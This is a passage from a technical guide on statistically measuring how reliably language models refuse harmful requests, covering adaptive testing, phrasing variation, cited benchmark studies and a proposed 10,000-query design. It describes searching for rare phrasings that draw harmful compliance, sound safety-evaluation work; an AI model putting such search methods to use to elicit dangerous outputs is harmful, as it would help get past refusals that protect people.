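When a, b and the phrasing effects are already known, a tester can choose requests by how much they would reveal about θ. The *Fisher information* of a request at robustness θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the predicted probability of refusal. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all requests. A request with a = 1.5 provides 0.56 units of information when the model refuses it half the time, but only 0.11 units when the model refuses it 95% of the time. One query of the first kind is worth about five of the second.

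*Adaptive testing* uses this formula to tailor the test to each model. The program starts with a mid-range estimate of θ, sends the most informative request at that value, updates the estimate from the response and repeats. A *fixed short test* instead gives every model the same requests, chosen to be informative over the whole range of θ.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both adaptive selection and a fixed test on models left out of the fit. Estimates of the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had 18% to 34% less error with ten adaptively chosen requests than with ten random ones. With 25 requests, adaptive selection reduced the error by 4% to 21%. With 50, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. A fixed 25-request test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random requests.

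Using ten adaptive requests reportedly cuts the amount of testing by 97% to 99%, but using ten random requests would cut it by just as much. The adaptive requests do give an error 18% to 34% lower. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, matching that would take about 15 to 23 random requests.

The gain from adaptive selection differs greatly between benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well short tests reproduced the ranking of ten held-out models. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 adversarial prompts, six adaptively chosen items gave an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the full test, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, 17 random requests did slightly better than 17 adaptively chosen ones (0.92 against 0.90). On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while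 adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

One reason for these differences is that a benchmark may have only a few highly informative items, so an adaptive test has little advantage left once it has used them. A random sample also represents the whole benchmark, whereas the most informative requests can come disproportionately from one kind of harm. Finally, some requests may look informative only because the estimates of a are unstable, especially when few models have been tested.

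Adaptive testing also requires a lot of data before it can be used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected close to a million responses to estimate a and b. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive testing for expensive tests that people will repeat on many models, and suggest running the full benchmark if it is needed only once.

### Choose the request, then draw the phrasing

An adaptive test with many phrasings per request has to choose both a request and a phrasing. Glas and van der Linden proposed a two-stage rule for exam questions that come in families of clones. The program first chooses the family that is best at the current estimate of θ, then draws one of its clones at random.

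In a refusal test, the program would calculate each request's information from its family curve, which is flatter than the curve for a single phrasing. In the earlier example with a = 1.5 and s = 1, the family's discrimination was about 1.12, so its maximum information is 0.31, compared with 0.56 for a single phrasing. The program would therefore be less likely to choose a request whose phrasings vary a lot than one with the same a and a small s.

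Choosing the phrasing by its information as well would usually be unwise. In that example, the model refuses the average phrasing 95% of the time and a phrasing two spreads harder 50% of the time. The harder phrasing is more than five times as informative, so the program would keep selecting phrasings like it, and the observed refusal rate would fall far below the family average of 90%. Correcting for this requires accurate difficulty estimates for individual phrasings, which testers rarely have, while drawing phrasings at random requires only the family's distribution of difficulties.

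### Ranking models and finding rare failures

A request that nearly every model refuses is almost useless for ranking models. If the refusal probability is 99.9% and the discrimination a is 1.5, the request provides 0.002 units of information, about 1/250 of the maximum, so an adaptive test would rarely send it. But if the request is for help with a biological weapon, one harmful response in 1,000 may matter more than frequent failures on a mildly harmful request.

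Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models had the same result, because such items contain no information about differences between those models. This is reasonable for estimating a and b, but a new model might be the first to fail one of the removed items, and someone using the shortened benchmark would not find out.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* argues that multi-prompt testing has a different purpose in safety than in capability research. Capability researchers usually average over wordings to get a fair score, whereas the study measures whether a model fails on any of the tested forms of a harmful request. These two aims require different samples of wordings.

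*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive method closer to the second aim. Each prompt has its own refusal probability, and the method estimates how many prompts have a probability above some threshold. After every response, it updates its estimates and repeats the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty in that count. It does not estimate θ or need data from other models.

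In a test with GPT-4o-mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the method was no better than repeating every prompt equally often when the threshold was 0.95. With thresholds of 0.8 or below, it reached the same accuracy with 54% to 84% fewer queries.

The difference comes from how many refusals it takes to be confident about a prompt. A tester who initially treats all refusal probabilities as equally likely needs 13 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the probability exceeds 0.8, 58 to be sure that it exceeds 0.95, and nearly 3,000 for 0.999. With a low threshold, the program soon finishes with the safe prompts and can concentrate on the doubtful ones, whereas a high threshold makes it use most of its budget on the safe prompts. Adaptive repetition can therefore find prompts that fail fairly often, but it needs many queries to show that failures are very rare.

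A model can have a high average refusal rate and still almost never refuse a particular request. In the same data, GPT-4o-mini refused most of the 100 requests reliably, but Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

A tester can divide the queries between estimating the average refusal rate and searching for dangerous responses. The average should exclude queries chosen because earlier responses looked dangerous, since including them would make the model look less safe than it is.

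### A design for 10,000 queries

A developer could test a new model as follows, starting with a pool of 400 direct harmful requests in ordinary harm categories. The division of queries is a judgement, and nobody has tested this exact design.

| Stage | Queries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 50 requests, six phrasings, three repeats | 900 | Estimate the variance components |
| Random sample: 400 requests, ten phrasings, one repeat | 4,000 | Estimate average refusal |
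| Second repeat for 1,000 random phrasings in that sample | 1,000 | Separate wording from random variation |
| Harmless requests: 250, with four phrasings each | 1,000 | Estimate over-refusal |
| Search: 20 new phrasings for each of the 100 most serious requests | 2,000 | Look for dangerous phrasings |
| Fresh repeats: 50 for each of the 22 phrasings that look worst | 1,100 | Estimate their harm probabilities |

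With the variances used above, the random sample would give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the 400 requests and 1.1 points for the wider population of similar requests. If phrasing matters little in the pilot, the developer can use fewer phrasings and add requests. If judges disagree a lot, the developer would do better to grade the stored responses with several judges and have people check a sample, neither of which requires more queries to the model.

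Each serious request gets 30 phrasings in total, from the random sample and the search, and these can miss dangerous phrasings that are rare. If one phrasing in 20 is dangerous, the chance of drawing none is 21%, and it rises to 74% if only one in 100 is dangerous. A tail forecast can extend the result somewhat, and an adversarial search can look for phrasings that the random sample would never include.

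With only one model, this design measures refusal rates and how much they vary, but not θ. A group that tests many models could send them all the same phrasings, fit the family model and keep the estimates as an item bank. It could then check each new version with an adaptive test of perhaps 25 requests, with phrasings drawn at random. Before a release, it could run the full design.

### What to report

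Readers need enough detail to see what a refusal result covers and how uncertain it is. A report should include:

- the version of the model, the dates of testing, the system prompt, the temperature and any separate filter;
- where the requests came from, and whether the result is meant to apply only to them or to similar requests too;
- how the phrasings were made and checked, and how many the writers or rewriting model refused or rejected;
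- the numbers of requests, phrasings and repeats, and which queries were random and which depended on earlier results;
- the judge's version and instructions, with its rates of false alarms and missed harm on responses that people labelled;
- the number of harmful responses and the average rate of harmful compliance, with an interval that allows for the choice of phrasings;
- the variance components, with intervals;
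- the rate of over-refusal under the same settings;
- for the worst phrasings, how many the tester tried and the results of fresh repeats;
- for any θ, the models and requests used to fit the scale, the evidence that one dimension is enough, and the accuracy of predictions for phrasings left out of the fit.
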